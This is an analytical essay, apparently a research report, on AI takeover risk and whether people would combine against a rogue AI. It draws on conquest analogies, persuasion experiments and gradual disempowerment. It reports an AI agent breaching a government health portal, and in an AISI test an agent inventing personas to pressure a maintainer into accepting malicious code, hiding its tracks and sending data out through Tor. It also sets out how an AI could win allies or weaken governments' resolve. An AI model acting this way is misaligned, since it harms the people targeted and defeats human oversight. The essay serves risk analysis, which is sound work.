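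AISI tests models on simulated cyberattacks. One has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. But the network has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that gets further than its rivals in these tests might still fail against a security team that was watching for it.

In at least one real case, a model behind the frontier helped defend against more advanced ones. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself from OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rates GLM-5.2 as significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The case is encouraging for Lee's idea, but nobody has shown how much difference GLM-5.2 made, and the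 agents weren't trying to defeat Hugging Face. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks attackers have the advantage because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

Epoch AI has published evidence that a model six months behind the best can still do damage. Firefox's developers publish their security fixes before users receive them, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Such models make the world more dangerous, but they also make a lead less decisive, because weaker rivals could hurt the leader.

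### Whether AI progress has begun to feed itself

The doubling time would shrink most if AI took over the work of improving AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that once a machine was smarter than any person, it could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow if good ideas also become harder to find. They ask whether progress could keep speeding up without more human researchers, more chips or more of any other outside input.

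The loop they study runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. Its strength is the product of three quantities:

- **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that it takes a third as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. The effort that went into research also roughly tripled each year, so this quantity is about 1.
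- **The effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities.** A model gains about 6.5 points on Epoch's index each time efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7.
- **The effect of AI's abilities on research.** This is how much more productive AI research becomes with each extra point, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1, each extra point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

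Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff said in a later survey that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. With this estimate, the strength of the loop is about 0.6.

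The survey is weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that well-calibrated answers to such questions are difficult to get, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give about 4% a point. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI tools improved a great deal. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 19%, well above the threshold. The estimate is fairly good evidence that progress hadn't become self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but it is a poor guide to the next year.

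A loop too weak to sustain itself can also widen a lead. At a strength of 0.6, each gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. A company with a loop that strong would eventually progress about 1.75 times as fast as a rival with the same staff and chips but a loop of 0.3. In practice, rivals can often buy the same AI tools, but a company that kept its best research model to itself would not share the advantage.

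### Evidence from inside the companies

Outsiders can't see most of AI's contribution to its own development, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up that development. AI companies have begun to publish internal figures. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

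OpenAI claims to have an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of AI work for every day of human work, whereas before June people still worked more hours than AI. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though they had many more chips to run them on. But people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning.

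These figures measure activity, and OpenAI itself doesn't expect progress to rise as fast as they do. More code is useful only if somebody can check it. At Anthropic, human review has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The figures show that AI is doing a large and growing share of routine research work, but not that it has removed the need for human judgement or more chips.

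Even if AI passed the 15% threshold, the acceleration might soon stop. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 hours of computing time, and AI can improve only one of them. However good that process becomes, the total can't fall below 50 hours, so efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and rivals might soon catch up with a leader that had one.

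Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues finds that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. If that continues, a company couldn't get far ahead with better algorithms alone, but it could if it also had most of the chips.

AI might also improve quickly only at work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. This wouldn't give an AI factories or an army, but it might well give the AI a large lead in hacking, because an attacker can tell at once whether a break-in has worked.

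Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast and the earlier ones could both be right, since an AI might build its successor no faster than people built earlier AIs.

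### Slowing down

A general slowdown would make any given lag less dangerous. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, a rival seven months behind would trail by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.4. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. If the leading company slowed down alone, its smaller lead would help preserve a balance, but a less careful rival could overtake it.

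Slowing research also takes more than restricting one model. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its security rules for the Astra model, and within a week its use of chips for training and experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. Its researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

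## Whether people would combine against a rogue AI

An AI ahead of each of its rivals could still lose to all of them together. Many people expect it would, because a takeover would hurt almost everyone. In a civil war, each side has supporters who hope to gain by winning. But if an AI took power, presidents, generals, billionaires and voters would all lose control over society's main decisions, so they should easily agree on whom to fight.

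Karnofsky, who imagines hundreds of millions of AI copies acting together, doubts that people would get much warning. He points out that revolutions often start suddenly, when people see a chance to act together and win, and thinks AIs might do the same. One reader replied that people could start fighting just as quickly, but admitted that humanity's record on global problems isn't flawless.

People could stop a takeover by uniting only if four things happened in time:

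1. Somebody detects what the AI is doing.
2. They attribute it correctly, which means finding out which AI is responsible and whether a person ordered it.
3. Enough people with the power to stop it agree that the threat is real.
4. Those people accept the cost of stopping it.

The last two can fail even if everyone would be better off uniting. Suppose each of ten countries would lose 100 units in a takeover. To remove the rogue AI, countries have to switch off many of their own AI systems. Each country that takes part loses 20 units by doing so and raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. If all ten take part, each loses 20 instead of 100. But taking part reduces a country's own expected loss from a takeover by only 10, so a country that considers only its own interests does better to leave the job to the other nine.

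Doubt about the threat makes governments even less likely to join in. Suppose a government values rescue from a rogue AI at 100 and would have to give up 20 to help. If it sees only a 15% chance that the threat is real, even a certain rescue is worth only 15 to it, which is less than it would give up. A large country might still act alone. If it was sure of the threat and its participation raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points, it would gain 30 by giving up 20.

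### Conquerors who found local allies

The peoples of sixteenth-century Mexico also had a strong common interest in keeping Cortés out, but tens of thousands of them fought on his side. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses this conquest and two others to argue that a rogue AI could win without being stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo took his figures from Wikipedia, and some of the ranges are wide.

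Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with roughly a thousandth as many soldiers as Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. The next year his men had to fight their way out of the city, lost heavily, and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. From there Cortés organised a general uprising. Some cities joined him, some stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, some tried to remain neutral, and some joined and later left. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 warriors on the Aztec side. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled the whole region.

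The Tlaxcalans knew who the Spaniards were, having fought them in 1519 before making peace, so detection and attribution were not the problem in Mexico. But they disagreed with the Aztecs about who the main threat was. The Aztecs were their longtime enemies, while the Spaniards were a few hundred strangers who looked useful and easy to outnumber.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, at the end of a civil war over the throne, and captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including the city-state of Malacca, which had a much larger army. Kokotajlo attributes these conquests, and Cortés's conquest of Mexico, to somewhat better technology combined with more skill in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish weapons and training could have conquered Mexico. The Europeans had practised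 elsewhere, and Pizarro's plan resembled Cortés's. By analogy, an AI might not need new weapons. One human faction could defeat the others by following the AI's advice, and the AI would end up ruling through the people who obeyed it.

The main objection is that smallpox accounts for much of the conquests' success. Barnett, who made the earlier argument that strong AIs would have little reason to fight people, points out that the disease reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war, and by one estimate 60 to 90% of the population within a few years. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease cut the defenders' strength by nine-tenths, the conquests would still show that a small force can take over a region 1,000 times its size, instead of 10,000 times, which he found almost as striking. Barnett thought a society that loses 90% of its people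 keeps much less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses as well.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that disease didn't help Albuquerque, and Barnett replied that Albuquerque took ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos" to his essay but later withdrew the caveat. In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that reading histories of the period hadn't changed his overall view.

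Barnett is probably right that the epidemics make Mexico and Peru poor evidence of what a small advantage in skill can achieve. But the epidemics don't explain why Tlaxcala sided with the Spanish. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and the survivors still disagreed about whom to fight.

Other readers thought Kokotajlo underrated the invaders' weapons. One quoted a military historian who considered Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of the Old World. Another stressed horses, arguing that infantry need practice to withstand a cavalry charge and that Inca armies won more open battles once they were used to facing cavalry. If Pizarro needed steel and cavalry, a rogue AI would need a comparable advantage, such as in hacking or drones.

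The conquerors also had a home country. Kokotajlo says the reinforcements they received were nowhere near the full strength of Spain or Portugal, but he accepts that people may have listened to Cortés and Pizarro at first because they claimed to represent a large state. Many of Cortés's extra soldiers were men the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, so the invaders were divided too. After his defeat in 1520, Cortés could retreat and recruit. A rogue AI that lost its first fight might not get that chance, because people would search for its copies and switch them off.

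Robert Clive's victory for the East India Company at Plassey in 1757 is in some ways a closer comparison, because he won without an epidemic and on behalf of a company. Mir Jafar, who commanded the army of Bengal's ruler, had agreed to change sides and took much of the army with him. The Company went on to tax and govern Bengal while relying on Indian soldiers and clerks. An AI that still needed human workers could rule in a similar way.

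Threatened states sometimes combine. European monarchies formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815, and France repeatedly broke them up by defeating some members and making separate peace with them. The coalitions eventually won because they could lose several times and try again, but people might get only one attempt to stop an AI takeover.

Learning from other people's defeats can help a weaker side resist a stronger one. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's weapons were far behind, but it kept its independence, partly because its leaders had seen what Western powers did to China. No country has yet lost to an AI, so people would have to learn from failed takeover attempts and smaller incidents.

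### How an AI could win people over openly

An AI could gain human allies without hiding what it was, most simply by paying them. If an AI ran a company that employed half a town, its workers would have a reason to oppose anyone who wanted to shut the AI down, even if they distrusted it.

A rogue AI could also offer useful help to people with enemies of their own. A party behind in the polls or a government losing a war may accept an adviser it would otherwise refuse. The Tlaxcalans made a similar choice when they allied with the Spanish against the Aztecs. People who accepted the AI's help might believe they could end the arrangement later.

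Others might help out of sympathy. People who think an AI can suffer, or that its owners treat it unjustly, could oppose deleting it without wanting it to rule anybody. People can also become attached to an AI. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company gave paying customers access to the older model again. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o did not plan this. Protesting is far from supporting a takeover, but the episode showed that people can organise against retiring a model just because they want to keep using it.

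Persuasion could bring in people who start with no such interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom AI or human persuaders tried to influence. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with the control group.

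| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Extra shift AI produced (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average, once the researchers allowed for chance.

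AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Limiting AI to human length and speed eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters and reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

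In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in people's opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. They found no lasting effect on donations.

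An AI that wanted a loyal following would therefore have to keep talking to people, as popular chatbots already do. But it might need some people's help only briefly. A manager who approves a payment or an engineer who delays a shutdown by a day doesn't have to still agree with the AI six months later.

The experiments don't show that AI could persuade a general to surrender. The participants had little at stake, and nobody was arguing the other side to them. In a real dispute over a dangerous AI, people would also hear from its opponents, some of whom would have AI help.

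A rogue AI might also succeed without persuading anyone to support it, by making governments doubt that it is a threat. In the example of the ten countries, a government that sees a 25% chance of a real threat would gain by joining a united effort that was certain to work, because the expected benefit of 25 is more than the 20 it would lose by joining. Lowering its estimate to 15% would be enough to keep it out. AI produced shifts of about ten points in the experiments, but those shifts were in agreement with a policy, which is different from belief in a threat, and a government has advisers and intelligence agencies.

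### A breach that its victim missed

An incident in Australia tested detection and attribution on a small scale. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It found a way to make the portal's server follow its instructions without an account or password, and read internal files and settings.

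Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
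| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a security flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announced the breach | 97 |

The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email.

The Australian government never detected the break-in. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company began that review after the Hugging Face incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The earlier breach served as a warning, as it should have, but this depended on the developer keeping records, searching them and telling the victim.

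OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and the email. He also said investigators would ask why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

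The breach did little harm. The agent saw aggregate statistics and file names, OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. That may partly excuse the slow response, but nobody could know the breach was minor until somebody had found and investigated it. Australia learned what had happened from the company responsible, and then reacted firmly. The government has since set up a taskforce, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

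### A maintainer who said no

A month after the Medicare breach, an AI agent had to get past a person while AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. AISI had given the models open access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

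In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to press one of them for approval. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened it only in an isolated system built for dangerous files.

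Neither of them had to know that an AI was behind the code. Distrusting the code was enough, which makes ordinary caution a more robust defence than one that relies on identifying who is responsible. But their caution didn't alert AISI. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of that alert, but the unauthorised behaviour had begun three days earlier.

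A maintainer who rejects a rogue agent's malicious code protects other projects only if the rejection leads to a warning. Suppose every maintainer has a 95% chance of rejecting the code, and the agent tries 50 projects. If the rejections go unreported, the agent has a 92% chance of getting its code into at least one project. If one rejection in ten leads to a report that gets the agent shut down, each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 9.5% chance of exposure, so the agent succeeds before anyone stops it only about a third of the time. Even fairly rare reporting makes a large difference, as long as somebody acts on the reports.

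AISI warns against reading too much into the case, since it can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Some of the tasks also had faulty instructions that led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some runs without this fault. AISI adds that several of the attempts failed narrowly, because people were vigilant and not because of any technical barrier.

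### Rival governments

Governments are best equipped to stop a rogue AI, but they have strong reasons to distrust each other's reports about one. Suppose an AI in an American data centre attacked power stations in China. The US government might truthfully say that nobody had ordered the attack, but it would say the same even if it had given the order. It could make the claim more believable by handing over the AI's records or letting Chinese inspectors watch the shutdown, but either step would reveal secrets to a rival.

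The United States and China took a first step towards dealing with this in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

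The channel was apparently still being set up in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on plans to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its summary of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

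A warning channel could help with detection and attribution, because a government that hears early about an escaped AI is less likely to mistake the AI's actions for an enemy attack. But neither government is obliged to use the channel, and a country that had lost control of an AI would have to admit this to its main rival when its own defences might be weakest. OpenAI took four weeks to write to a friendly government, even though it had much less to lose by doing so.

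The contest over chips also makes it harder to share the burden of stopping an AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the United States announced new limits on China's access to AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. If the United States proposed that both countries switch off their most capable systems, Chinese officials might suspect that it wanted to preserve its lead, while American officials might suspect that China would use the pause to catch up. A government that feared its rival more than it feared AI would be in much the same position as Tlaxcala, and might accept an AI's help for the same reason.

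The United States and the Soviet Union worked together in the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, because neither could be safe from the disease while it survived elsewhere. Yet the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon during the same period. Rivals may similarly be able to cooperate against a rogue AI without either giving up the technology that produced it.

Politicians in one country may also disagree about the threat. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump calling the technology "almost completely good", though he also said people had to watch it. In the same month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on artificial superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published a warning about losing control of it.

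AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen on one rule, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the rule. It matters for resistance to a takeover because soldiers and officers can fight a rogue AI, or refuse to fight for it, only while they still make the decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two countries need to specify which decisions must stay in human hands. Otherwise, he expects commanders under the pressure of war to come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

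## When society depends on AI

Hospitals, banks and ministries may come to rely on AI, just as commanders may. Writers disagree about how this wider dependence would affect the risk of an AI takeover. Some think an AI that benefits from a society has little reason to attack it. Others think governments and companies have looked after people partly because they needed them, and would have less reason to do so once AI did the work.

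### Getting rich within the law

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argued that AIs with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people, because they could pursue their goals openly. The more people value an AI's work, the more it can earn this way and the more it would lose by rebelling. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar case for giving AIs contract and property rights.

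Barnett later distinguished two ways people might lose control. In violent disempowerment, AIs take over by force. In peaceful disempowerment, they work, trade and gain influence lawfully until they hold most of the wealth and authority. People in the peaceful case lose their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making, but Barnett stipulates that they keep their lives and legal rights and don't end up dramatically poorer. He thinks many could become richer.

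Suppose people own all 100 units of the world's wealth today. Decades later the total is 1,000, of which AIs own 800 and people own 200. People are twice as rich and can buy far more of anything machines make cheaply. But when they bid against AIs for farmland, which is in fixed supply, they have only a fifth of the money.

One of Barnett's critics asked about a case like this, in which AIs lawfully buy up farmland for other uses and many people can no longer provide for themselves. That outcome wouldn't be peaceful by Barnett's standard, but this label wouldn't make any of the sales illegal.

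Barnett compares people to the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. Manufacturers grew rich mostly without taking the landowners' wealth. Some landowners invested in industry and did well, although landowners as a class stopped running their countries. The comparison is fair for Britain, but Russia's landowners lost their estates without compensation in 1917, after others had gained the power to take them.

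Another reader doubted that AIs would get rich, because if companies can copy AIs freely, an AI's wages should fall until they barely cover the cost of running it. Barnett replied that early AIs would join a labour market much like today's, where pay is well above subsistence, and that limits on creating new AIs could keep their wages well above subsistence too.

This disagreement matters because the pacifying effect depends on how much AIs earn. If they earn almost nothing, honest work gives them little reason to stay peaceful. Lawful wealth is most likely to keep them peaceful when they earn a lot, but that is also when people's influence shrinks fastest.

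Another objection is that AIs might obey the law only while they are gathering wealth and trust, then break it once nobody can punish them. An AI that already owned most of the economy would have less to gain from a coup, but it would also have less reason to fear punishment.

Peaceful disempowerment isn't an AI takeover as long as people accept it. But they might accept each step and later regret the result. If they then tried to take back control and couldn't, they would be in the same position as people who had lost a war.

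### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose everything even in a world like Barnett's peaceful scenario, where nobody sets out to harm them. They don't assume that any AI seeks power or disobeys its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep large institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is a side effect of being needed. A company has to pay people because it can't run without workers, and a state has to keep its soldiers and taxpayers reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second influence because nobody has seen a society without it. It weakens as AI replaces human work, and so does deliberate action, because a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers'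 work.

People are both the main workers and the main customers in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of American output for over a century, while consumer spending makes up around 70%. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the buyer earns one too. If AI did the work, workers would lose their pay and buy less, and companies would have less reason to make things for them.

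People might not see this coming. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. This may be because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable until machines can do most of those too. A decade of rising pay would then be a poor guide to the next decade, just as the growing number of American horses in 1900 was a poor guide to their later numbers.

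States have needed people for taxes, administration and defence. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights, and investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within two generations. Even a totalitarian state needs willing police and soldiers. A state with AI police, AI officials and tax revenue from AI companies would need far less from its citizens. It might still hold elections, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

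According to the paper's argument about culture, ideas have until now needed people to believe them and pass them on, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. But AI systems can now write, recommend and read material themselves. The paper's early example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, these became part of later models' training data, and another company's model would then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

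The cultural part of the argument is less convincing than the other two. Sydney did little harm, and most AI-written material still has to attract human readers or customers to make money. Culture would stop depending on people only if AIs became an audience with their own money or power, which would mostly result from changes in the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem from one to the other. For example, the state could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, but those people would then depend on the state. A worker who pays $15,000 a year in tax has some leverage over the government because she could withhold it. If she loses her job and receives $30,000 a year from the government instead, she is comfortable, but she has lost that leverage and the government could stop her payments. Companies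 with growing profits would also have more to spend on lobbying to keep those payments low.

Competition is supposed to drive the process. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that tightly restricts its AI falls behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

They make a good case that governments and companies have had selfish reasons to treat people well. They don't measure how much of that treatment depends on those reasons rather than on elections, habit and ordinary decency. If only a little does, losing those reasons would leave people poorer and less influential but still in charge. The amount is hard to measure because no society has yet done without its people's work, though some governments have needed almost no taxes from their people.

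### The oil-state comparison

Economists speak of a "resource curse" when a country rich in oil or minerals ends up with a worse government or a weaker economy than its wealth would suggest. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to have a similar effect. Governments and companies that earn their money from AI would have little reason to invest in people, because educating them would no longer bring in much revenue.

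A government that gets 80% of its income from taxing workers loses most of its money if they stop work in protest. One that gets 80% from oil wells loses at most a fifth, as long as the wells keep running. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison, and add that an oil-funded government can spend its oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal.

Norway is the usual example of an exception. It had been a full democracy for more than half a century when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and its voters have since made sure that much of the money goes into a public fund. This suggests that people who already control the state can keep control of a new source of wealth.

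Oman is a less reassuring exception. In 1970 Sultan Qaboos deposed his father during a rebellion in the south, then spent much of the country's oil income on schools, hospitals and roads. He wanted to modernise the country, but he also needed to stop the rebellion from spreading. Omanis benefited greatly but gained no control over the government. Part of their leverage was the threat of revolt, which AI police might remove. Kuwait also has oil and has long had an elected parliament, but its emir suspended the parliament in 2024.

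Political scientists also dispute how common the curse is. In a 2011 study covering many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that oil and minerals didn't generally make countries more authoritarian. Some countries with oil would probably have been dictatorships without it.

AI could make a government less dependent on its people than oil does, because even the richest oil state needs soldiers and clerks, and AI might replace them. On the other hand, oil money often goes directly to the government, while income from AI goes first to companies and their shareholders. If many people own shares, more people will defend that income. Drago and Laine therefore want AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, wide access to it, and stronger democratic institutions before the money arrives.

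### A ruler with loyal machines

AI could most directly end a ruler's dependence on other people by doing their jobs. In selectorate theory, a ruler stays in power by rewarding a winning coalition, the supporters whose backing the ruler needs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could replace that coalition with AI systems loyal to one person.

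The ruler in the earlier example had $1,000 a year and needed ten supporters. A challenger could offer each of them $100 to defect, and she could keep them loyal by paying each about $34 a year. Now suppose that AI that obeys only her can fill a place in her coalition for $10 a year. The challenger has no such AI, so he must still find ten people.

| Places filled by AI | What she must pay people | What the AI costs | What she has left |
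|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $340 | $0 | $660 |
| 8 | $68 | $80 | $852 |
| 10 | $0 | $100 | $900 |

The saving helps her, but the change in the last row matters more. When AI fills eight of the ten places, the two remaining people can still bring her down by walking out together, but when it fills all ten, nobody can. She also no longer has to worry that poor health will lose her support, because an AI that obeys her doesn't consider whether she will be alive to pay it next year.

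If the challenger also had loyal AI, he would need only two people and could offer them $460 each. The current ruler would then have to pay each about $154 a year to keep them. Competition between rulers would make the last essential people rich but would not help the other 998.

She is in most danger just before machines replace her supporters. Suppose the ten supporters are receiving $60 each and learn that she will replace them all next year. Each can expect $60 by staying and $100 by defecting immediately, so they should defect while they are still useful. She could prevent this by hiding the plan, or by replacing them one at a time so that the others hope to keep their places. Soldiers and officials who want to preserve their power to refuse therefore have to object early, while the first replacements still look harmless.

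Forethought gives an example of how this could happen without an open plan for a coup. During a crisis with a rival country, an army hurries to buy robot soldiers. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but doesn't train them which to put first. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of them carry it out. Robots wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces could be kept from intervening.

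A company's chief executive could also tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would design the one after it, and eventually the army would buy robots that passed every test but still obeyed him. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

All of this assumes AI much more capable than today's, including robots that can fight. It also assumes that the AI is loyal, which developers can't yet ensure. Forethought mentions that a ruler who replaced human guards with AI that only seemed loyal might hold power for a while and then lose it to the AI, turning a human coup into an AI takeover. By then, the ruler would have dismissed the soldiers and officials who could have resisted.

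### What three interruptions in 2026 tested

People could stop most of these developments while they were still willing to switch AI off, and their willingness depends on what they would lose by doing so. Suppose a society would lose 1,000 units in a takeover, and a shutdown would certainly prevent it. If the society would lose 10 units in the shutdown, ordering one is worthwhile once the chance of a takeover passes 1%. If it would lose 300, a government that weighs only these losses will wait until the chance passes 30%, and by then it may be too late.

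Many organisations would already lose something if they lost access to AI. Birchall (2026) reports in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* that Anthropic has over 300,000 business customers, and that the European Union depends on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products and infrastructure. These figures indicate how widely AI has spread and how few domestic suppliers Europe has, but they don't measure how badly anyone would manage without AI. The 80% covers all digital technology, not just AI, and a business customer may be a bank or one programmer with a subscription.

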